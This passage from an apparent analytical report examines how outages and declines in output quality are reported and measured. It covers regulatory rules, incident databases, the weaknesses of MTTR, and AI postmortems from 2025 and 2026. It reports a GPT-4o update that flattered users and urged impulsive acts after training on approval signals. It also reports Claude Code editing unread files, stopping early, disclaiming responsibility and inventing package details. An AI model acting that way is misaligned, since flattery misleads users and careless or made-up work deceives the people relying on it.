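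| EU directive on network security (NIS2), for cloud providers | the provider | a complete outage of over 30 minutes, or over an hour of limited service for 5% or 1 million of its EU users, whichever is fewer | 24 hours | a month after a fuller notice, itself due at 72 hours |
| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | telephone companies | outages of at least 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | 2 hours for most companies | 30 days |
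| US bank regulators | banks | serious disruption to their business or customers | 36 hours | none |

DORA has applied since January 2025. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds include harm to more than 10% or more than 100,000 of the service's clients, disruption of more than 10% of usual daily transactions, more than two hours of downtime, effects in two or more member states, and costs above €100,000. A malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss also qualifies without crossing a second threshold. When a power failure hit Google's data centre in London in October 2026, CityNews reported that the financial company Revolut had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe. A bank with similar problems could cross the downtime and geography thresholds in an afternoon.

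A firm sends its DORA reports to its supervisor and must tell its clients about a major incident that affects their financial interests. The European authorities publish only anonymous totals, so a customer cannot use them to compare two banks' outages.

The American telephone rules define the size of an outage most clearly. They multiply its length by the number of users it could affect, so 30,000 people without service for half an hour reach the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes exactly. An outage that cuts off a million people for 29 minutes comes to 29 million user-minutes, but the company needn't report it because it lasted less than 30 minutes. Telephone companies' reports used to be public. In 2004 the FCC extended the reporting duty to mobile networks and made the reports confidential, after the Department of Homeland Security argued that they could help attackers. The FCC now shares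 them with state and other federal agencies that agree to keep them confidential. Customers therefore can't use the reports to choose a phone company, although two decades of them exist in a common format.

The American bank rule covers accidents as well as attacks, and it also requires a bank's suppliers to warn it of disruptions likely to last four hours or more. In November 2026 a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments at several banks. If Chase judged the disruption serious enough, it had 36 hours to tell its regulator, but the public has no way to know whether Chase did so. News reports disagree on whether the cause was a hardware bug (CityNews) or a software bug (International Business Times).

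The 2022 US federal law on reporting cyber incidents in critical industries covers acts "without lawful authority", so it excludes accidents such as Microsoft's outage, which the company's own update caused. Britain is moving closer to the European approach. Since January 2025, its financial regulators' rules have required incident reports from any technology supplier that the Treasury designates as critical to finance. The cyber security bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would require data centres and firms that manage other companies' computers to report incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. They would also have to tell any customers whom an incident is likely to harm.

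DORA covers insurers, so in principle it could apply to the slowly worsening claims program. At its worst, the program wrongly decided 4.4% of a month's claims, which is below the 10% thresholds. The cost threshold is based on the insurer's losses, and wrongly refusing claims saves it money. The trouble did last longer than the 24-hour threshold, but meeting one threshold isn't enough. DORA also defines an incident as something that compromises the security of a firm's systems, and a program that gives worse answers on sound computers hardly fits. Even if a supervisor read the definition broadly, the 24-hour reporting deadline would run from when the insurer became aware of the incident, and the insurer never became aware of it.

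## Comparing outages across companies

Regulators collect outage reports in standard formats but keep most of them confidential, so anyone else who wants to compare companies has to rely on published material. There is far more of that than there used to be, but Talluri and colleagues point out that cloud services still have no standard reliability evaluation like those public agencies provide for cars. Researchers have tried several times to build a comparison from public reports.

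### Counting headlines

Li, Liang and colleagues (2013), in *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment*, searched Google for news of outages at Amazon, Rackspace, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce between 2007 and 2012. They used only third-party media, to exclude problems that had attracted little attention, and found 112 outages. Only 78 had a reported cause. Apart from those about Amazon and Rackspace, few reports said where the failure occurred.

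Even a known duration can be hard to interpret. The longest durations reported for Gmail's outages in 2008 add up to about 71.5 hours, or 99.18% availability. But Gmail averaged only 10 to 15 minutes of downtime a month that year, or about 99.97% availability. An unlucky user could have had 99.18% while the typical user had 99.97%, and a company would naturally advertise the higher figure.

Three years later, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) published a larger study, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, covering 32 services, including Gmail, Netflix, Facebook and Amazon's cloud. For each service and each month from 2009 to 2015, they searched for news of an outage and read the first 30 results, which gave them 1,247 reports about 597 outages. They found no published cause for 355 of the outages (59%). The reports gave a duration for 69% of the outages and described the repair for only 24%.

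The researchers calculated that 25 of the 32 services averaged less than 99.9% availability, which they treated as a best-case estimate because some outages never reach the news. They replaced the services' names with codes and asked readers not to rank them. The service with the most outages, a social network with 23 a year, shows how a ranking could mislead. Most of those outages were reported in the company's own press releases, so it probably looked worst because it was the most open.

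The two studies also report different causes, although their years overlap. Li and colleagues attribute more than a fifth of outages to human mistakes, while human error makes up 4% of the causes that Gunawi and colleagues recorded. The difference comes from how they classified causes. Li and colleagues counted wrong settings as human mistakes, whereas Gunawi and colleagues put them in a separate category and recorded human error only when a report mentioned it.

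### A database of incident reports

In 2021 Verica, a company that specialised in deliberately breaking parts of software systems to test how the rest would cope, launched the Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID. It collects public accounts of software failures since 2008, from social media posts and status pages to full postmortems. Its staff record details such as duration only when the report includes them. At the end of 2021 it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. In the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022), the researcher who ran the database, put the total at almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations.

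The number of reports per organisation therefore rose from about 3 to about 16, while the number of organisations hardly changed. Much of the growth presumably came from status pages, which contain many short notices. The highest count since then, "over ten thousand", comes from the podcast episode *The Truth About Incidents with Courtney Nash*. The latest annual report appears to be the one for 2024, which Techstrong TV's *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* describes as a study of how automation can make incidents worse. Nash has since joined the research firm Forrester, and a conference programme lists her as a former co-founder of the VOID. Researchers still use the data, and Aldea (2025) studied 348 of the reports for a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*.

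According to InfoQ, the 2021 edition found that companies resolved 53% of incidents within two hours. "Resolved" means customers could see the incident was over, though engineers may have kept working for days. Durations were heavily skewed, with most incidents short and a few extremely long.

About a quarter of the reports in that edition contained a root-cause analysis. VOID's *The Verica Open Incident Database* says that the number of these reports did not keep pace with the collection's growth in 2022, and describes this as a welcome sign that large companies are moving to deeper analysis. That may be true of some companies, but if thousands of the new reports were brief status notices, which rarely contain any analysis, the share would have fallen even if no company had changed its methods.

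The 2022 edition also found no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. Nash had both figures for about 7,000 incidents, and only two companies showed even a tiny effect. Length still matters to customers, who would rather lose their email for an hour than for a day. But companies assign severity themselves, and a company may put more people on a severe incident and so end it sooner. Nash calls duration "grey data" because someone has to decide when an incident began and ended. If the durations are that unreliable, they could hide a real relationship.

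### The trouble with average repair time

Companies often summarise their incidents with mean time to resolve (MTTR), the total length of all incidents divided by their number. According to Dark Reading, the measure comes from manufacturing, where it was the average time to repair a failed part. Parts of the same kind wear out in similar ways, so the average is a reasonable guide to the next repair, but software incidents vary much more.

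Suppose a company has ten incidents in a quarter. Nine last an hour each and one lasts 11 hours, so the mean is 2 hours. Then its engineers become twice as fast at everything. Next quarter, nine similar incidents last 30 minutes each, but the tenth is an enormous job that would have taken 116 hours at the old pace and now takes 58. The mean is

(9 × 0.5 + 58) / 10 = 6.25 hours

The engineers have halved the length of every incident, but the company's MTTR has tripled. The median, the length of the middle incident, is a better measure here because it has fallen from 60 minutes to 30.

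MTTR also doesn't measure how often incidents happen. If the company had prevented all nine short incidents in the first quarter, leaving only the 11-hour one, its MTTR would have risen from 2 hours to 11.

 

Nash showed her audience the average incident durations at several companies and said they were surely already checking whether Cloudflare was doing better than Atlassian, which makes software for teams. The averages couldn't show this. For example, Wistia, a video company, appeared to have a terrible quarter because of a log update that took 116 hours and didn't worry anyone much.

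### Would a real improvement show?

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), a report for Google, Štěpán Davidovič tested whether MTTR would reveal a known improvement. He used 2019 incident records from three companies, which had between 103 and 609 incidents each that year. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a practitioner's analysis, summarises the method. A program draws two random samples of incidents and shortens every incident in one of them by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that worked. It then compares the two averages and repeats this many times.

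With samples of about 50 to 300 incidents, MTTR didn't reliably show the improvement, and it often showed one when the program had changed nothing. The median was unreliable too, because real incidents vary far more than the nine identical ones in the example above. Davidovič concluded that these statistics are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and about a third of the time the average duration rose even though the program had shortened the incidents.

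*Measuring Incident Duration* then asks how many incidents would be enough. It assumes that durations follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 70 minutes, and one incident in twenty lasts more than nine hours. A 10% cut shifts the average logarithm by

ln(0.9) = −0.105

while chance typically shifts the difference between two samples of n incidents by

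1.25 × √(2 / n)

where 1.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithms. With 100 incidents in each sample, chance contributes about 0.18, which is more than the improvement itself. The simulations agree:

| Incidents in each sample | Real cut in duration | Trials that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
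| 100 | 50% | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of records before a change and 40 years after it to reliably detect a 10% improvement. Eighty companies could supply the same number of incidents in one year. According to the analysis, incident durations are therefore useful for comparing large groups of organisations but of little use for assessing any single one.

Comparing outages across companies works only if the companies measure the same thing. More data reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct a difference in definitions. A company that starts the clock when an engineer declares an incident will look faster than one that starts it at the first failed request. Companies may also stop the clock at different points. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes "to mitigation", which can come long before engineers have finished the repair.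 Microsoft's two accounts of its November outage give end times about 12 hours apart.

Nash proposes that instead of MTTR, companies count the people and teams involved in each incident, the employees who read the write-ups, and the near misses. IBM already records attendance at a monthly meeting about incidents, which draws 85 to 100 people. Such figures may help managers see whether their staff are learning, but outsiders couldn't use them to choose a supplier.

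### Reading the reports with language models

Gunawi and colleagues had at least four people review each outage, which limits how many reports this method can cover. Language models can read far more reports. *FAIL* (2024) used them to identify 2,457 software failures in news articles, and found that similar failures often recurred within and across organisations.

*Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,087 incident notices published by AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Two researchers labelled 460 of them by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Six language models then extracted facts such as the service affected and the start and end times. The best average accuracy was 95% for AWS, 81% for Azure and 77% for Google Cloud.

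For comparing outages, how much a model's accuracy varies between companies matters more than its average accuracy. The best model got the start time right in every Azure notice and in 96% of AWS's, but in only 65% of Google's. A table of outage lengths built this way would contain many more errors for Google than for AWS or Azure, and readers would have no way to see them. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind today's, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

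A better model can't extract what a company left out, though. Chu and colleagues could test extracting causes only on Azure's notices, because AWS and Google don't publish detailed causes in theirs. Even for Azure, the best model put the cause in the right category only 74% of the time.

The number of notices is no better as a measure of reliability, because it mostly reflects a company's publishing habits. Chu and colleagues found 2,186 notices from Google for 2016 to 2021 and 127 from Azure for 2019 to 2024. Cetin had counted 211 Azure failures for 2018 to 2020 alone, presumably from a different set of records.

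### Which comparisons hold

Public reports support comparisons of the kinds of things that go wrong. Upgrades were the most common cause that Gunawi and colleagues recorded, at 16%, and in Google's analysis of its own postmortems, most outages also began with a change. The exact shares aren't reliable, because companies may be more willing to explain some failures than others, and 59% of the outages in the Gunawi study had no explanation. But changes were a leading cause in two very different sources, so an operator can treat them as dangerous without knowing the exact percentage.

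Comparing individual outages in detail works even better. Gunawi and colleagues studied why services with plenty of spare equipment still go down. They found that spare equipment helps only if software notices the fault, switches over correctly and finds a working backup, and they collected examples of failure at each step. They also describe "recovery storms", in which the attempt to recover overloads the system. In 2010, Facebook's software responded to a faulty setting by flooding its databases with queries, and the resulting failures produced more queries. The backlogs of leases at AWS in 2025 and of traffic at Microsoft in 2026 did similar damage. In 2014, a faulty script at Dropbox reinstalled machines that were still in use, an error similar to that of Google's disk-erasing program. Engineers can learn from such accounts without knowing which company fails most often.

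Rankings of companies by reliability aren't trustworthy, because the companies decide what to announce, when an incident starts and how severe it was. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) reported that providers commonly say little about their failures and sometimes don't admit to them. It described mandatory reporting as unlikely, though governments have since introduced some reporting requirements.

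A ranking of insurers would have the same fault. If one insurer rechecked a sample of its claims and published an error rate of 3.2%, it would look worse than a competitor whose program made twice as many mistakes but whose managers had never checked for them.

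## When an AI system's output gets worse: the postmortems of 2025 and 2026

Companies have little incentive to announce that their product's answers got worse, but two AI companies have published detailed postmortems about it. OpenAI published one in May 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two, in September 2025 and April 2026. In each case the service kept answering, so a chart of failed requests would have shown little or nothing. The three postmortems show how well methods built for outages work when the problem is the quality of the answers.

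### An update that people liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by scoring answers the model writes and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

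The update then passed nearly every check. It generally did well on prepared questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. No test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the good test results over the staff's impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

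The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because its measures include users' thumbs-up ratings, which training had just taught the model to earn more of. An answer that wins approval by flattery would score well in both training and the test. Similarly, if an insurer judged its claims program by claimants' satisfaction, a program that paid every claim would look like an improvement.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its full account on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began. The account gives dates and a probable cause, but no figures for how many people received sycophantic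 answers or how much more sycophantic the answers were.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed something odd had no announced change to connect it with. OpenAI promised to announce even small updates in future, test for sycophancy before launch, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

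### Three bugs in one month

Complaints about Claude began in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback. It investigated only when they became more frequent late in the month, and found three separate bugs.

The earliest bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first, the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

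The share of people affected was larger than the share of requests because each person sends many messages. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one doing so. The chances weren't independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud were much less exposed, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests going to the wrong server, and those who used it through Google's cloud were hardly exposed at all.

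On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. It also caused obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug took longer to understand. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and picking at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token, and it added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to steps in the calculation that used numbers of different precision and so could give different answers about which token was most likely. In late August 2025 they shipped a rewrite that fixed this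 and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, though only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Like Microsoft's gateway defect, it had done no visible harm until another change exposed it. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which it found was no longer much slower.

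Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had used canary releases. It says the tests missed the decline because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that scores only the finished task may miss it, and because test results vary a good deal by chance. The routing bug also affected few requests at first. If the wrong servers cut Claude's success rate on a benchmark from 80% to 60%, and 0.8% of requests went to them, the average would fall by 0.16 percentage points, which is much too small to see in an ordinary test run. Even in the worst hour, it would fall by only 3.2 points. A test run on correctly configured servers would have shown no fall at all, and Anthropic has promised to run its evaluations continuously on the live service.

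Engineers also had trouble looking at the bad answers because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when staff can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback. The company therefore depended on users to supply examples. An insurer wouldn't have this difficulty with its claims program, because its auditors can open any claim file.

The public learned about the bugs in stages. Anthropic first disclosed a fault that had affected its Opus 4.1 model for 56.5 hours from 25 August. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison called the notice notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic described two more bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, and thanked users for the "detailed community reports" that had helped to find them. Three days later it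 added another model to the list of those affected. Anthropic also wrote in the entry that the second of these bugs had affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but it reported in its postmortem of 17 September that it had never reproduced the bug on that model and had reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic had the code, the records and a list of recent changes, but it was still unsure which of its models had been giving worse answers.

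### A month of complaints about Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, explains another decline, this time with no change to the models themselves. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software it uses around the models in Claude Code and two related products.

One of the changes was deliberate. Claude usually gives better answers when it reasons longer, but this takes more time and uses more of a customer's allowance. Claude Code reasoned for so long that it seemed frozen to some customers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. Its tests had detected a slight loss of intelligence, which the company accepted in exchange for much shorter waits on most tasks. Claude Code displayed a notice about the change, and most users left the setting at medium. After further complaints,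 Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.

In the same postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". That is defensible if "models" excludes a product's default settings, but customers receive the model and its settings together. As with a service-level objective, whether what happened on 4 March counts as a failure depends on the target, and Anthropic changed the target after hearing from customers.

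On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to save time and money when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again at every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April.

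Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the testers already knew the code contained a bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise over a month of harmless changes.

The last change was a two-sentence instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt when it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because the model tends to write a lot, the instruction told it to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus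 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. A customer who hears that an update "showed no regressions" therefore learns little without knowing which tests the company ran.

Anthropic says it began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. OpenAI took the same step when customers complained about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* sets out the company's plan to move all employees to the customers' setup until it had resolved the matter, and to run extra evaluations on each combination of hardware.

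Customers also complained about how Anthropic handled the decline. Nine days before the postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers had noticed a decline, and that an Anthropic spokesperson had pointed out that the company had listed the effort change in its log of updates. The day after the postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. InfoQ (2026) quotes a reader who objected to unannounced changes in the system prompt because the company's published benchmark results may describe a product that customers are no longer using. This is a good point, since customers can't tell from a model's version number whether its instructions have changed.

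### Time and size

The three postmortems together describe seven faults:

| Change | Share of use affected | Days until fix or reversal | Days until full public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | not published | 5 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers, 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 | 43 |
| Corrupted text, 25 August 2025 | not published | 8 | 23 |
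| Lost likely tokens, 26 August 2025 | not published | 9 for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | 22 |
| Lower default effort, 4 March 2026 | not published | 34 | 50 |
| Discarded reasoning, 26 March 2026 | not published | 15 | 28 |
| Limit on answer length, 16 April 2026 | not published | 4 | 7 |

The dates are precise enough to calculate with, but the size of each problem is mostly missing. A company gives the share of requests that went wrong in only one case, where it could count them because each misrouted request had visibly gone to the wrong server. Nobody can count flattering answers, or sessions in which the model forgot things, that way. The column of fixes makes the routing repair look quicker than it was, because the repair took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own service and Google's, and longer on Amazon's.

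Faults that began with a launch to all users ended soonest. OpenAI reversed its update within five days, and Anthropic removed the length limit after four. The routing bug, which affected less than 1% of requests for its first three weeks, lasted 30 days. By comparison, Amazon's engineers traced their October 2025 outage to DNS in 50 minutes.

### A customer measures the decline

Some of the best evidence about Claude Code came from outside Anthropic. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, wrote on Claude Code's GitHub page that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that "we" had searched months of logs to find out why. News reports usually credit her with the analysis, but the original version, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing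 for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), shows that the logs came from another GitHub user, apparently a colleague, who had Claude write the report from his own data.

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, including every file it opens and every edit it makes. The analysis covers 6,852 of these session files, from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 actions. Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for each edit. It read 2.8 between 13 February and 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand actions.

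The number of files read per edit is a useful measure because a computer can calculate it from ordinary telemetry, and nobody has to judge the quality of the code. It is a rough gauge of care, since a programmer who changes a file without reading it will probably make mistakes. An insurer could similarly count how many of a claimant's documents its program opens before refusing a claim. A fall from six documents to two wouldn't show that any refusal was wrong, but it would be a good reason to have somebody check.

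The measure can also change for reasons other than a decline in quality, and the user's work was changing too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he moved to between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects, and his requests to Claude rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The baseline period is two weeks long and, judging from the figures on unread files, contains roughly 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 from 8 to 23 March. Logs from January would have made a better baseline, but they no longer exist.

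One of the most quoted figures is weaker evidence still. The user wrote a program that catches Claude when it tries to stop early or disclaims responsibility for a problem. According to the report, the program fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase it looks for after Claude had used that phrase in a particular incident, and the report calls the program unnecessary in the earlier period. Because the program was built from the later incidents and apparently was not running earlier, this contrast is to be expected.

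The report attributes the decline to shorter reasoning, and says that a change in what Claude Code displays then kept users from seeing it. The program began hiding Claude's reasoning from users on 5 March and hid all of it by 12 March, which roughly matches the worst period. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that the change affected only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. Logs saved while the reasoning was hidden don't contain it, so Claude, which read them for the analysis, might have concluded that it had stopped thinking.

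Cherny's objection weakens the report's explanation but not its main measurement, reads per edit, which is based on Claude's actions. The logs record those actions whether or not they show its reasoning. To allow for hidden reasoning, the report used the signature attached to each block of reasoning. Where both were visible, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). From signatures alone, the report estimates that reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February, before the program hid any of it.

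Cherny didn't dispute that fall and named two changes that could have contributed. On 9 February, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, and on 3 March, by his account, it lowered the default effort. He described the new default as a "sweet spot" for most users. His reply is dated 6 April in the Hacker News discussion, *Issue*, one day before Anthropic reversed that default.

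The logs show why it is hard to find a cause from outside the company. The change in effort and the hiding of reasoning came within a day or two of each other, and the report tied the fall in quality to when the reasoning was hidden. Anthropic can separate the effects of two such changes by running the program with only one of them, as it did with the lines of its system prompt. Customers can do this only if the company provides a setting for each change.

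Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after and 2.5 in the week of 2 March, so most of the decline came before or during the week of the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem. The timing fits the arrival of adaptive thinking better, though the decline could also reflect different work. Hours after his main reply, bcherny told another user that adaptive thinking seemed to be at fault in some of that user's sessions. Claude had invented a version number and a list of software packages on turns where it hadn't reasoned at all, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested switching the feature off. One person in the discussion reported a huge improvement from this, but another got similarly poor results with it off. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had ruled it out or was treating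 it as a separate matter.

### When people notice before the monitors do

Users' reports mattered in all three postmortems, and a study of Microsoft's internal records suggests that this is common for AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's generative AI services, such as the one that sells access to OpenAI's models, and compares them with incidents in its other cloud services.

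| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to bring an incident under control (undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

An operator can usually reduce missed incidents by making its monitors more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. The AI services did worse on both, which suggests that their monitors were poorer and not just set to different thresholds. Chen and colleagues note that many teams had adapted monitors from other kinds of cloud service. Some of what those monitors measure, such as failure rates and response times, would look normal when a model gives a bad answer promptly.

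Chen and colleagues point out that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, when monitoring is often incomplete. That could account for part of the gap. If people had detected 13.7% of incidents in the finished AI services, as they did in Microsoft's other services, and every AI service had had the same number of incidents, people would have had to detect about 67% of incidents in the unfinished services to produce the overall figure. This seems high, though not impossible. The data end in February 2024, and Microsoft has had time since to build better monitors.

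The researchers also sorted severe incidents by symptom. In 14.5% of them, the model returned an answer without raising an error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Poor answers alone made up 10.7% of severe incidents. In some cases, worn-out chips produced gibberish. Chen and colleagues say that users often reported these failures, but give no detection rate for them. Their data can include only reported incidents, so the 14.5% excludes any decline in answer quality that nobody noticed.

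Microsoft's engineers resolved only 15.2% of the severe AI incidents by returning to an earlier version, although most of those incidents involved slowness or failed deployments rather than bad answers. In the postmortems, companies resolved five of the seven faults by reversing a change. Published cases may therefore be the easier ones, in which a company could find the change responsible and undo it.

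### Complaints are a poor gauge

Users often notice problems first, so counting their complaints is an obvious shortcut. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla of 471 days of Downdetector reports from the United States. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four AI products together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

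More people did complain, but the method exaggerates the rise for a growing product. Users filed almost no reports about Claude until mid-July 2025, nearly 200 days into the 471-day period. Those quiet days lower the median, so an ordinary bad day in 2026 could easily exceed ten times that figure. Reports about Claude nearly tripled from February to March 2026, when Claude Code was getting worse, but the totals don't separate people who got poor code from people who couldn't log in.

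Operators' notices can be just as ambiguous. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's status page entry *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced that the company was investigating "a potential issue" with one of its models. "Degraded performance" is a standard status label that can mean slower answers or worse ones, and the opening notice didn't specify which. A customer could not have told from it whether to recheck that morning's work.

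### What a slow drift would lack

Every fault in the three postmortems began with a change the company made on a known date, so engineers could test the recent changes one by one. Claude's users described a broad and inconsistent decline, but it consisted of separate steps that affected different people at different times. Checking recent changes may not help with the insurer's program, because its error rate can rise when only the claims have changed.

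Restoring an earlier version is also less useful against drift. GPT-4o's previous version gave more balanced answers as soon as OpenAI restored it, because the people asking questions in May were much like those in early April. Last year's version of a claims program would still be processing this year's claims, and if nobody has changed the program, that version is already running.

OpenAI and Anthropic each controlled the whole system, so each could investigate and repair its own fault for everyone. But an insurer might buy a model from one company, hire a contractor to write the model's instructions, and design the claim forms itself. The model company's records wouldn't show a change in the forms, and the insurer's might not show a change in the model.

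The AI companies also had many customers who could judge the answers. A programmer finds out quickly whether code works, uses the tool every day, remembers what it could do last month, and can compare experiences with thousands of others online. The insurer has many customers too, but each one may make a claim only every few years and has no recent decision to compare the new one with.

Of these cases, the routing bug came closest to slow degradation. Before 29 August, it affected a steady 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users complained, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the ones it usually received. The company began to investigate only after complaints became more frequent, and by then two other bugs had appeared. If the share had stayed at 0.8% and nothing else had gone wrong, the bug might have gone on for months.

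## Measuring the quality of delegated decisions

Customers can't judge a plausible refusal letter the way programmers judged Claude's code, so an insurer that wants to know whether its claims program is getting worse has to measure the decisions itself. It could start by adopting a service-level objective that counts correct decisions, as a software team's counts successful requests.

### An error budget for decisions

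The indicator is then

SLI = correct decisions / valid decisions

Suppose a second insurer also decides 10,000 claims a month and sets an objective of 95% correct decisions. Its error budget is 5%, or 500 wrong decisions a month. If quality falls to 93%, the program makes 700 wrong decisions a month, the burn rate is 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.4, and a 30-day budget runs out on day 22.

The first insurer's program would have met this objective every month, even though its error rate rose from 2% to 4.4% over two years. An objective for decisions therefore needs a limit on decline as well as a minimum standard. For example, it might allow the error rate to rise by no more than one percentage point above its level at launch.

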